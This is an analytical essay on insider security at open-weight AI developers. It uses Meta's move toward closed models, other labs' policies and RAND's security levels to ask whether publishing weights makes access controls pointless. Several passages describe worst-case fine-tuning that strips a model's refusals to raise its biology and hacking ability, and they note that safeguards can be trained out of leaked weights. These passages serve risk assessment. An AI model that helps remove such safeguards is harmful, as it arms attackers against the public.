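OpenAI published the study behind its comparison of gpt-oss with existing models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025), along with the model. The researchers played the role of an attacker with money, expertise and good training software. They produced versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open models.

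The versions deliberately trained to be dangerous did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. They scored slightly higher than other open models on some biology tests, but on most of those tests at least one existing open model came close without any such training. If anything, this comparison overstates the danger gpt-oss adds, since an attacker could have trained the other models too. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

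If the results had been worse, OpenAI could have kept the model private, provided nobody had leaked it in July. The study also created private files more dangerous than the one OpenAI published. Leaking those files would probably have added little, because the results that made gpt-oss look safe to publish also showed that its dangerous versions had limited capabilities. A developer that runs the same study on a stronger model cannot count on that. The worse the results, the more dangerous the copy on the testers' servers, and the more it matters who can access it.

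The argument from choice also exposes a bias in judging controls by the models that a company has published. Those are the models that passed. Suppose a hypothetical developer tests 20 models, publishes 19 and withholds one as too dangerous. An early leak of any of the 19 would add 2 units of harm, and a leak of the withheld model would add 400. On average a leak adds (19 × 2 + 400) ÷ 20, or about 22 units. Someone who looked only at the published models would estimate 2 units and conclude that guarding them was hardly worth the trouble. Until testing is finished, however, the developer doesn't know which of the 20 it is dealing with. (The figures are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on how often a model fails and how bad it would be.)

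The argument has force only if the developer might decide against release. If a company would publish whatever the tests found, an early leak only makes the weights public some weeks sooner. The senators complained, more or less, that Meta had not made a considered decision about releasing LLaMA. A public promise to release can also weaken the argument, because it makes a late refusal embarrassing. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 more than nine weeks before it published them with its test results. But it took the time to train the model further, and it made no such promise about 1.3, so it seems to have kept some options open.

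Publishers also have commercial reasons to guard their weights before release, whatever the risk to others. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open's licence requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before using the model in their products. A leak would give nobody a legal right to use the model, but Meta would have to pursue copies it never meant to make public.

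### If the wait is short and the model is already behind

A sceptic could accept all of this and still reply that the stakes are small, because most open models spend only weeks or months in private and many are weaker than something people can already download. Muse Spark 1.2 fits this description well. Two Chinese models rank above Muse Spark Open. By Lambert's dates, the first, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July, almost three weeks before Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 to anyone. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) already listed Kimi K3 among the leading open-weight models on the day Meta made its promise. The second, GLM-5.3, followed on 18 August. So for nearly all of the 71 days, a control that protected only Muse Spark 1.2 had almost no value.

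The reply is much weaker as a general rule for publishers. It assumes a fixed wait before release, but delays are common and hard to foresee. Meta's "next few weeks" became more than nine weeks, and OpenAI postponed its model twice. A worrying test result would delay release further, or perhaps prevent it. So the exposure period tends to be longest for the models that would do the most harm if they leaked.

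It also assumes that the developer knows early on how its model compares with public ones. General rankings cannot show this for dangerous skills, so developers need the tests they run before release. Open-weight developers also don't always trail closed ones. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it was near the top of all the models that Epoch AI tracked, including closed ones.

Finally, from the beginning of September, the people who could have leaked Muse Spark 1.2 may also have had access to Muse Spark 1.3, which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described as ahead of any current Chinese model. Separate rules for each model would let a company loosen controls on the weaker one, as long as access to it did not help staff reach the stronger one. A developer could reasonably do this once early tests of dangerous capabilities show that a model is well behind those already public. Until then,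 it has little to go on except its hopes for the model, and developers usually hope that a new model will be better than the rest.

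## Larger and newer models that developers keep closed

A model awaiting release needs protection until its release date. Some models are never released, because the developer reserves them for its own products, uses them to train smaller models or loses interest in them. Their weights need protection until the public has something as good or the developer deletes them. Most companies known for open models hold such weights, although a few seem to publish their best models. Meta, for example, published its main language models for years, but over the eighteen months after April 2025 it came to withhold the strongest.

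### Behemoth, the teacher of two published models

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and described a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Scout has 109 billion parameters, Maverick 400 billion and Behemoth nearly two trillion. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, describes Behemoth as the company's most powerful model yet and the teacher of the other two.

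Meta used Behemoth to teach Maverick through a form of distillation. For most of Maverick's training text, Meta ran Behemoth to estimate the probability of each possible next token. Maverick then learned from both the actual next token and Behemoth's estimates, with the balance between them shifting during training. Meta reported that this made Maverick substantially better. Some of Behemoth's ability therefore reached the public through Maverick, but anyone with Behemoth's weights could have used them to teach further models, as Meta did.

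Meta never published Behemoth. It planned to release the model at a developer event in April, then in June, and then in "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. Its engineers were reportedly struggling to improve the model much. Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, cites the Wall Street Journal for the news of the delays and adds that people inside and outside Meta were asking whether very large models had stopped getting better. *Llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's personal website, attributes the project's end to poor performance.

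Meta seems to have kept Behemoth private because it was a disappointment, and there is no sign that anyone thought it too dangerous. A leak could still have mattered for a while, since Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading closed models on several science and mathematics tests. But few people could have run it, because at one byte per parameter the weights take up about two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips.

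Behemoth has very probably lost any lead it had over public models. Maverick scored 18 on a general capability index when it came out. A year later, Meta's first Muse Spark scored 52 and the open model GLM-5.1 was not far behind, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* shows. Behemoth has no score on that index, but it would have to be far better than Maverick, which it helped train, to compete with models people can now download. Developers may therefore not need to protect a model's weights permanently, even if they never release them.

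### How Meta came to close its main model

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that senior members of Meta's new superintelligence lab, including Alexandr Wang, had discussed, but not decided on, setting Behemoth aside and developing a closed model instead. A company spokesperson said that month that Meta would keep releasing leading open models, but that it had never released everything it developed and expected to continue training both open and closed models.

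In a public letter on 30 July, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This wording commits Meta to very little, but Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, both took it as a change of plan.

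They had reason to, because Zuckerberg had argued nearly the opposite a year before. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two of his earlier arguments. The first was that competition among developers was so close that publishing any given model would not give away a massive advantage. The second was that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors with less in check.

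In December 2025, Bloomberg and CNBC reported on a new Meta model codenamed Avocado, which the company might not publish. Meta launched it as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after nine months of work by Wang's team. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. The Decoder called Muse Spark Meta's first model without open weights, which is true only if one excludes models the public never got to use, such as Behemoth.

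Even then, Meta did not say it was giving up open release. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* reported plans to release a version under an open-source licence, and Wang spoke of opening future versions. Anyone deciding in April 2026 how well to guard Muse Spark could not have known whether its weights would stay private for months or permanently.

### Open and closed models side by side

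Meta began releasing open weights again on 10 August 2026, with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Glimmer learned from the closed Muse Spark, much as Maverick had learned from Behemoth.

The same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay against leaving control of AI to a few institutions. It rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. But Zuckerberg did not promise to release every model. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them, which implies that some models might not meet them.

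Zuckerberg also defended distillation by outsiders. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him on "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". If customers may train their own models on a closed model's answers, they can obtain some of its ability without anyone leaking the weights, which makes guarding the weights somewhat less valuable. But distillation through a paid service takes time and money, and the developer can watch for it and cut off the account. Someone with stolen weights can keep running the model in private for as long as their hardware lasts.

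Meta kept its next three models closed. It released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights, then introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), both Muse Wonder models have larger base models than the Muse Spark series, and customers can use them only through Meta's own services. Meta plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for its consumer app, which would make Muse Wonder another teacher model.

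Muse Spark Open, the altered version of Muse Spark 1.2 that had been private for at least ten weeks, came out three days after Muse Wonder. The two releases help to show that Meta now publishes a large model when it has a better one to keep closed. Size does not decide which models Meta opens, since Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Maverick. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, had reasonably described a split by size on 12 October, before Muse Spark Open came out, when the small Glimmer was open and the flagship was closed. Wang's account fits the releases better. He told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

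Between April 2025 and October 2026, Meta announced ten language models in the Llama 4 and Muse series, counting Muse Spark 1.2 and its open version as one. It published the weights of four: Scout, Maverick, Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. It kept Behemoth, the first Muse Spark, versions 1.1 and 1.3, and the two Muse Wonder models closed. The argument that publication makes controls on copying weights pointless therefore applies to fewer than half of these models, and not to Meta's best model as of October 2026.

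The six private models do not all need the same protection. Behemoth is probably obsolete. When Muse Spark 1.3 launched, Wang described it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If he was right, Muse Spark 1.3 led public models in general ability for 63 days, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Muse Wonder had a much larger lead. Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. A leak of Muse Wonder in mid-October would have given everyone a model well ahead of anything they could download, including the weaker model Meta published that same week.

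### Meta's reasons

Money is the most obvious reason for the change. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained Meta's openness partly by saying that selling access to models was not its business. By October 2026 Meta was charging developers for access and reserving Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its programming tool. It had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and, by Constantin's account, paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang. The Decoder suggests that spending on this scale has to start paying for itself.

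A developer can also earn money from open weights. Lambert notes that other prominent open developers use terms like those in Muse Spark Open's licence to get a share of the revenue when someone resells access to their models. Unlike income from a closed model, this income depends on companies obeying the licence, and Lambert expects many to ignore Meta's.

Wang gave "security and performance" as the reasons for holding back the most advanced models. It isn't clear why performance would be a reason. There is better evidence for the security reason, most of it from Meta's tests of the first Muse Spark.

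Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, sorts risks by whether releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta rated the model as "moderate or lower" risk for cybersecurity and loss of control. It could not rule out a substantial contribution for chemical and biological weapons, where it judged that Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" category before safeguards. The model scored well above human experts in some areas, such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

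Meta then added safeguards and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta looks for people who keep making them and monitors behaviour over long periods. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and the monitoring depends on Meta running the service. Meta also did not test retraining the model for harm, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights".

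Under that assumption, the controls on Meta's staff serve a purpose they did not serve while Meta was publishing its main models. If an employee leaked the weights, the service's rating as acceptably safe would no longer apply, and Meta's earlier finding of high risk would. A developer that plans to publish its model has to consider how dangerous it would be in anyone's hands, while one that relies on a closed service can put that question aside only while the weights remain secure.

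How much harm would such a leak have added? The high-risk rating does not answer this, because it measures what the model could contribute and not what it adds to public models. Meta did compare Muse Spark with three open models, which it does not name, on tests of the practical obstacles to making and using such weapons:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
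| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Muse Spark was ahead on chemical threats, behind on biological ones and level on the third test. By this comparison, a leak in April 2026 would have added much less than the "high risk" label suggests. However, the comparison may understate Muse Spark's risk, because Meta took these scores from the ordinary model, and a version trained not to refuse might have scored higher.

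Meta presents the finding as a reason to add safeguards, not as its reason for keeping the weights closed. Meta's plan for an open version, reported by Axios at the launch, also suggests that it did not see the danger as a permanent obstacle. Six months later, after further safety training, Meta published a newer model in the same series.

Those two decisions are hard to reconcile from the outside. Meta cannot monitor people who download Muse Spark Open, and they can remove its refusals. Perhaps public models improved enough between April and October that Meta's release added little. Perhaps the extra training did more than such training usually does, or Meta weighed the risk differently under its newer safety framework. Meta does not explain in the announcement how the April finding relates to the October release.

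Money and safety both justify guarding the weights, but for different lengths of time. A model loses most of its commercial value when customers move to a better one. The safety reason lasts until public models are as capable in the same dangerous field, which may happen before or after customers move on. Meta would itself lose sales if its weights leaked, so it needs no outside encouragement to guard against that loss, but most of the harm from a resulting weapon or cyberattack would fall on other people.

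### Other developers

OpenAI and Google each release open models but keep their stronger models closed. OpenAI's open family is gpt-oss, while Google's open models are called Gemma and its closed ones Gemini. By October 2026 the gap in capability was large at both companies. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any Western open model except Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Gemma and gpt-oss must therefore have ranked below all of those Chinese models, while the two companies' best closed models were among the strongest in the world.

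Alibaba is better known for open models than either. Its Qwen models are among those that other companies most often build on, but it has offered the largest ones, called Max, only as a paid service. Qwen3-Max, introduced in September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters, while the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba had published by then has 235 billion.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published models after replacing them. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when customers were already using Grok 4. Musk described Grok 2.5 as the company's best model of the year before and said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Under such a policy every model is eventually open, but each one spends about a year in private, including all the time when it is the best the company has.

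Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026 but had not yet released the weights when Lambert wrote on 17 October. Reflection had also announced Beam's scores before its weights were available. Both delays seem to have been the ordinary wait before a release rather than a decision to keep the models closed.

The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai come closest to the situation the argument describes. They appear to publish their best finished models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and have not said that they hold back stronger ones. But they do have models in training, and a company that publishes its best model every few months always has the next one on its servers.

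| Developer | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap | Position in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder Full | Open model behind two Chinese open models; closed one near the top of all models | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss family | GPT-6 Astra | Open family behind more than 20 Chinese open models; closed one near the top | October 2026 |
| Google | Gemma family | Gemini 4 Argon | As for OpenAI | October 2026 |
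| Alibaba | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Qwen3-Max | Closed model more than four times as large | September 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 | Grok 4 | About a year | August 2025 |
| Mistral | Large 4, once its weights are out | None stronger known | The wait before release | October 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | None known | November 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | None known | None known | October 2026 |
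| DeepSeek | V4 series | None known | None known | October 2026 |

Alibaba's closed models differ from its published ones in size, which is little indication of how dangerous they are. But at Meta, OpenAI and Google, the gap between published and closed models is so large that outsiders can learn very little from the published ones about what an insider could leak.

### Has Meta refuted the argument, or left its scope?

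Meta, the company that did most to make open weights respectable in the United States, now keeps its best model closed. This doesn't refute the argument that open-weight release makes insider weight-access controls irrelevant. The narrow claim, that controls on copying do nothing for a published file, is as true of Muse Spark Open as it was of Maverick, and people who make it can still agree that a closed model is worth guarding. Meta's decision also doesn't show that anyone there changed their mind about leaks, because a company that wants to sell access to a model will keep the weights even if it thinks a leak would harm nobody else.

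Meta's record shows that a company can publish models and still have a lot to guard. This was already true in April 2025, when Meta's reputation for openness was at its height and it was training Behemoth on 32,000 chips.

A defender of the argument could reply that an open-weight developer is one that publishes its best models, and that Meta stopped being one in April 2026. This reply has some merit, because terms like "open" are too generous for companies that publish a weaker model for publicity, and few people would call OpenAI an open-weight developer because of gpt-oss. If the argument covers only companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek, Meta's closed models don't count against it.

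Under this definition, the conclusion follows almost automatically, because a developer with nothing better than what it has published has no stronger finished model to leak. But the conclusion then applies to only a handful of companies, and to those only between releasing one model and finishing the next. It would also be odd to exclude Meta in the week it published the strongest American open model.

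The narrower definition is also of little use to the people who decide on controls, because they cannot tell in advance which kind of company they work for. In early 2025 almost everyone would have called Meta an open company. Within about a year it had a closed flagship, then renewed its commitment to open weights, then kept a better flagship closed and published an older one. A security team that followed these changes of label would have dropped its controls and rebuilt them more than once. It could have avoided this by basing its controls on whether Meta had published each set of weights and how far that set was ahead of public models.

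### Security habits after years of publishing

A company that has published its main models for years may be badly prepared to keep one secret. Its researchers are used to having the full weights, and their tools may depend on them. Old copies may be on unlisted machines, and partners may expect to receive weights before a launch, as they probably did with Muse Spark Open. Some employees may have joined because they believe in open release, and anyone who feels the company has betrayed that principle has a motive to publish a closed model.

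There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Meta guards the private data of billions of people, so it already had experience limiting staff access. It also says it rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up in the fourteen months before Muse Wonder. Replacing its tools would have given it an unusually good opportunity to build in restricted interfaces, and new staff from closed laboratories may bring stricter habits.

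There is almost no public evidence to decide between these expectations. Nobody seems to have compared a developer's internal security before and after it closed its models. Meta's April 2026 report lists measures to protect weights, including a search for copies missing from the central inventory, but gives no figures or start dates for them. The search suggests that Meta thinks unlisted copies may exist, though a careful company would look for them regardless of its history. There has been no confirmed leak of Behemoth or any closed Muse model, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders can't tell how many people have tried to leak one.

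Meta could provide better evidence by publishing how many employees could read the full weights of Maverick before its release and how many can read those of Muse Wonder, or how many unlisted copies its search has found. Outside testers could also try to take a harmless file the size of the weights from the systems that hold them.

Without such evidence, the case for keeping controls through an open period depends on how likely the company is to close a later model and how long rebuilding the controls would take. Suppose the hypothetical developer has published everything and drops a control that would reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 1%. There is a 40% chance that it will close its next model, and rebuilding the control would take six months. A leak of that model would add 70 units of harm. The expected loss from dropping the control is 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 70, or 0.42 units.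 At $1 million a unit, keeping the control is worth up to $420,000.

A company can reduce even that loss by starting to rebuild while the closed model is still in training. Muse Spark took nine months to build, which would have been enough time in this example. The chance of a later policy change is therefore a weak reason to keep an expensive control that slows research every day. It is a better reason to keep a register of copies, which takes little work to maintain and is very hard to reconstruct once people stop recording where the files went.

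## Training data, code and methods that publication leaves out

Even a developer that has published all its models has things that outsiders lack, because most open-weight releases include little of what went into producing the weights. An employee who leaves could take unpublished training code or knowledge of past experiments.

### What goes into a model

Apart from computing power and staff, producing a language model takes roughly the following:

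| Ingredient | What it is | Does an open-weight release usually include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, code and other material the model learns from | No |
| Filtering rules | How the developer chose, cleaned and mixed the data | A summary at most |
| Training code | The software that runs training across many chips | Rarely in full, though code for running the finished model is common |
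| Reward models | Separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | Rarely |
| Practice tasks | Problems with automatic checks for reinforcement learning, such as a broken program to repair | Rarely |
| Failed experiments | Records of ideas that did not work | Almost never |
| Plans for the next model | Its size, design, data and schedule | No |

Several of these rows don't apply to the K2 Team, an unusually open developer. Many other developers describe some of their methods in technical reports but usually leave out details that an engineer would need to repeat the work.

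Knowing which experiments failed saves a competitor the expense of repeating them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI methods, that this figure leaves out the earlier research and trial runs. Analysts have put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the same hardware serves many models, but a good part of the difference probably went on experiments that outsiders never saw.

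### What people can learn from the weights alone

A published weight file contains only the final values of numbers that training changed many times. Many different mixtures of data could have led to similar values, and the file doesn't record which one the developer used. It also leaves out the reward models and practice tasks that influenced the weights during training, and it usually contains no trace of failed experiments.

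Banerjee thinks that someone who steals weights learns the model's architecture "but not much else". A developer that publishes weights has to disclose the architecture anyway so that people can run the model. One reader replied to Banerjee that a thief might also be able to work out some of the training data. This is partly true, because models memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word, but those fragments are far less than the trillions of tokens in the training data and the rules used to choose them.

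Banerjee mentions an important exception. A model trained on a company's internal documents may learn the company's methods, and anyone with the weights could then get them out by asking the model. Companies have a reason to train on these documents, since a model that knows their code is more useful to their engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want companies to control which of their own methods go into training data. This matters most for developers that publish their weights, because they give them to everyone and cannot take them back.

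Outsiders can also train another model on the published model's answers. Since they have the weights, they can also train it on the probability the published model assigns to each possible next token, as Meta did when it used Behemoth to train Maverick. A competitor can copy some of the published model's ability this way, but still won't know how the developer produced that ability or what the developer has since learned to do better.

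### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the methods "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. The term covers ideas for training, post-training and running finished models efficiently, but not weights or raw data.

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't do this with an idea that engineers need to discuss, write down and turn into software. The idea ends up in code, documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

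RAND's team lists 44 ways to steal methods, 38 of them from its earlier report on weights. The six new ones include learning from former employees, getting a current employee to reveal something in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts the team consulted worried most about leaks through people, many of them accidental, such as an engineer saying too much in a conference talk. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit what former employees know.

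The report proposes five levels of security, each adding to the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of general measures | Examples of restrictions on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects attacks on important computers | Very few |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks, access according to a person's role | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
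| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Labels on sensitive documents, separated networks | No personal devices or removable drives, limits on screenshots, monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, planted false information to trace leaks | Two people to open the most sensitive material, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications and social media |
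| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, separate suppliers for separate projects | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company defines compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreements. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is hard on researchers, whose work often combines ideas from different areas.

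These restrictions affect daily work more than restrictions on weights do, because most people at a company never need to copy a weights file, but a researcher can hardly work without knowing the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first noticeable burdens at level 3 and think that levels 4 and 5 would completely change how a company operates. Their experts agreed about the lower levels and the importance of guarding against insiders, but disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures are worthwhile. Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research, so the views on how much these measures would slow research came mainly from security specialists.

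The report doesn't specify which methods companies should keep secret or which level they should aim for. A developer could reasonably decide that most of its methods need only level 2, particularly if it plans to describe them in a technical report a few months later. As with weights, secrecy matters only until publication or until someone else has the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may give one for years.

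### Who would gain from a leaked method

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief without these could still sell the method to a company that has them. Stolen methods are therefore more likely to benefit a competitor or a government than an ordinary criminal.

To a competitor, a method can be worth more than a model, because it can improve every model the competitor trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the requirement by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A competitor planning a training run with $100 million in computing costs could get the same result for about $35 million if it obtained a year's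 worth of methods it lacked, or for about $84 million with two months' worth. The value of guarding methods therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the developer's methods are, and a developer that publishes detailed reports with every model is unlikely to stay a year ahead for long.

Publishing a model's weights makes leaks of some unpublished methods more dangerous. Post-training takes little compute compared with pre-training, and so do many other ways of getting better results from a finished model, such as software that lets it plan a task and use tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such methods could let small teams, or even individuals, make public models more capable. Suppose a developer publishes a model and privately discovers an inexpensive way to make it much better at hacking. If an employee leaked the method, an attacker could apply it to the public weights without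 also having to steal the weights.

For most other methods, the case for secrecy is mainly commercial. People disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society, and RAND's team takes no side. The public has much less reason to insist on secrecy for these methods than for a method that makes public models dangerous.

### How developers that publish treat their staff

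In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 and, days later, sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had intended to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he left. In September it also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI twice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that in her first dismissal, in February 2026, she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI revised the suit, and Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI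 induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI denied wanting or having any of xAI's secrets and said that Li never worked there (Konduparty, 2026).

These rulings concern OpenAI's conduct. Whether Li took anything is the subject of the separate suit against him, and no court seems to have decided that question. The suits show that xAI considered its code and methods secret just after publishing a model. This is unsurprising, since xAI had published only a model it had already replaced.

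Companies also have a legal reason to keep controls that sometimes fail, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that let every employee copy its training code might find it hard to sue an employee who took it to a competitor.

DeepSeek is a better test because it publishes its best models. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. According to Firstpost, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some research staff. NDTV reported that, according to three unnamed sources, the aim was to prevent disclosure of trade secrets or even state secrets.

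It isn't clear who imposed the restrictions. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes them to the Chinese government, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says they could have come from either the company or the authorities. Several outlets repeated the story, but they relied largely on The Information and on unnamed sources, so the repetition adds little credibility.

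More support came in May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that China was extending its travel restrictions from DeepSeek to other private AI companies. Information Age names Alibaba as well as DeepSeek and says many of the people affected need official approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of DeepSeek's restrictions to 2026, which must be wrong if the March 2025 reports were accurate.

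Holding an engineer's passport does not protect a file, because he could send it abroad from his desk. It makes sense only as a way to limit what he might tell people abroad or to stop him from going to work for them. Strict rules on foreign travel belong to level 4 of RAND's scheme, which is meant to resist state hackers. If the reports are right, staff at DeepSeek, one of the world's best-known publishers of open weights, live under a restriction that RAND would expect only at a very secretive company. But if the government imposed the restriction, it is better evidence of what Beijing considers valuable than of DeepSeek's own views.

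Two other Chinese developers that publish models, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, have described the risk themselves. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. MiniMax told investors that its trade secrets and know-how were critical to its models' performance but harder to protect than its patents and trademarks. If employees or partners misused or disclosed this information, MiniMax said, it might lose its competitive advantage and have little legal remedy. It also warned that competitors could use its open technology to build rival products.

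Zhipu warns in its prospectus, according to an unofficial copy posted by saranormous, that people it hires from competitors might use their former employers' secrets, which could lead to lawsuits. It has also told shareholders that it gives staff only the access they need, requires approval at several levels and, in November 2025, held drills for data leaks and tampering with core data. It has continued to publish, announcing in June 2026 that its new flagship would come out under the permissive MIT licence (Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2*, under the company's listed name).

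Warnings to investors are weak evidence of what a company does. Lawyers include every risk they can think of, partly to protect the company, and MiniMax could have written the same warning without having any controls. Zhipu's list of measures is more informative, but it covers information security in general, including customers' personal data, and doesn't include how many employees can see the training code. Still, none of these four developers seems to have concluded that publishing weights leaves it with nothing to keep secret.

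### Developers that publish their data and code too

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has released its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The K2 Team has done much the same. Most of the table of ingredients therefore doesn't apply to these two developers, at least after a release. An employee who copies OLMo's training code takes something that anyone can download, and an engineer who explains the methods to a competitor reveals what the competitor could have read for itself.

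Even so, a fully open developer has some things to guard:

- Work in progress. Data, code and checkpoints for the next model stay private until release, though a leak may do no more than bring the release forward.
- Test questions. A test is useful only while models haven't trained on its answers. If an employee leaked a private set of questions, developers could no longer trust high scores on it.
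- Text removed for safety. A developer may filter out material that would help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing the remaining data is harmless in this respect, but the discarded documents, gathered in one place, could make a convenient reading list for the wrong person.
- Other people's information. This includes users' conversations, personal data about staff and anything a partner supplied in confidence.
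- Passwords and keys. Someone who has them can use the developer's computers or change what it publishes.

These are mostly ordinary secrets that a university department or software company would also have. RAND's first two levels would cover many of them, with tighter limits on a few files such as the discarded documents. Ai2 and the K2 Team come closest of any developers to justifying the claim that openness removes the need to stop staff from copying things. But they publish much more than weights, so their example doesn't support the claim for a company that publishes only a finished model.

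### Whether these secrets justify controls on weights

A sceptic could object that this is irrelevant because the argument was about weight-access controls, and training code isn't weights. A company may have excellent reasons to lock up its code, but they give it no reason to stop staff from copying a model that is already on Hugging Face.

Open-weight release makes insider access controls irrelevant for the published weights. Unpublished methods are a reason for staff controls in general, but not for guarding weights that everyone has. They are still relevant to decisions about weight-access controls because companies often protect all their valuable files with one security system. A company that dismantled that system because it had published a model would also expose its code and data.

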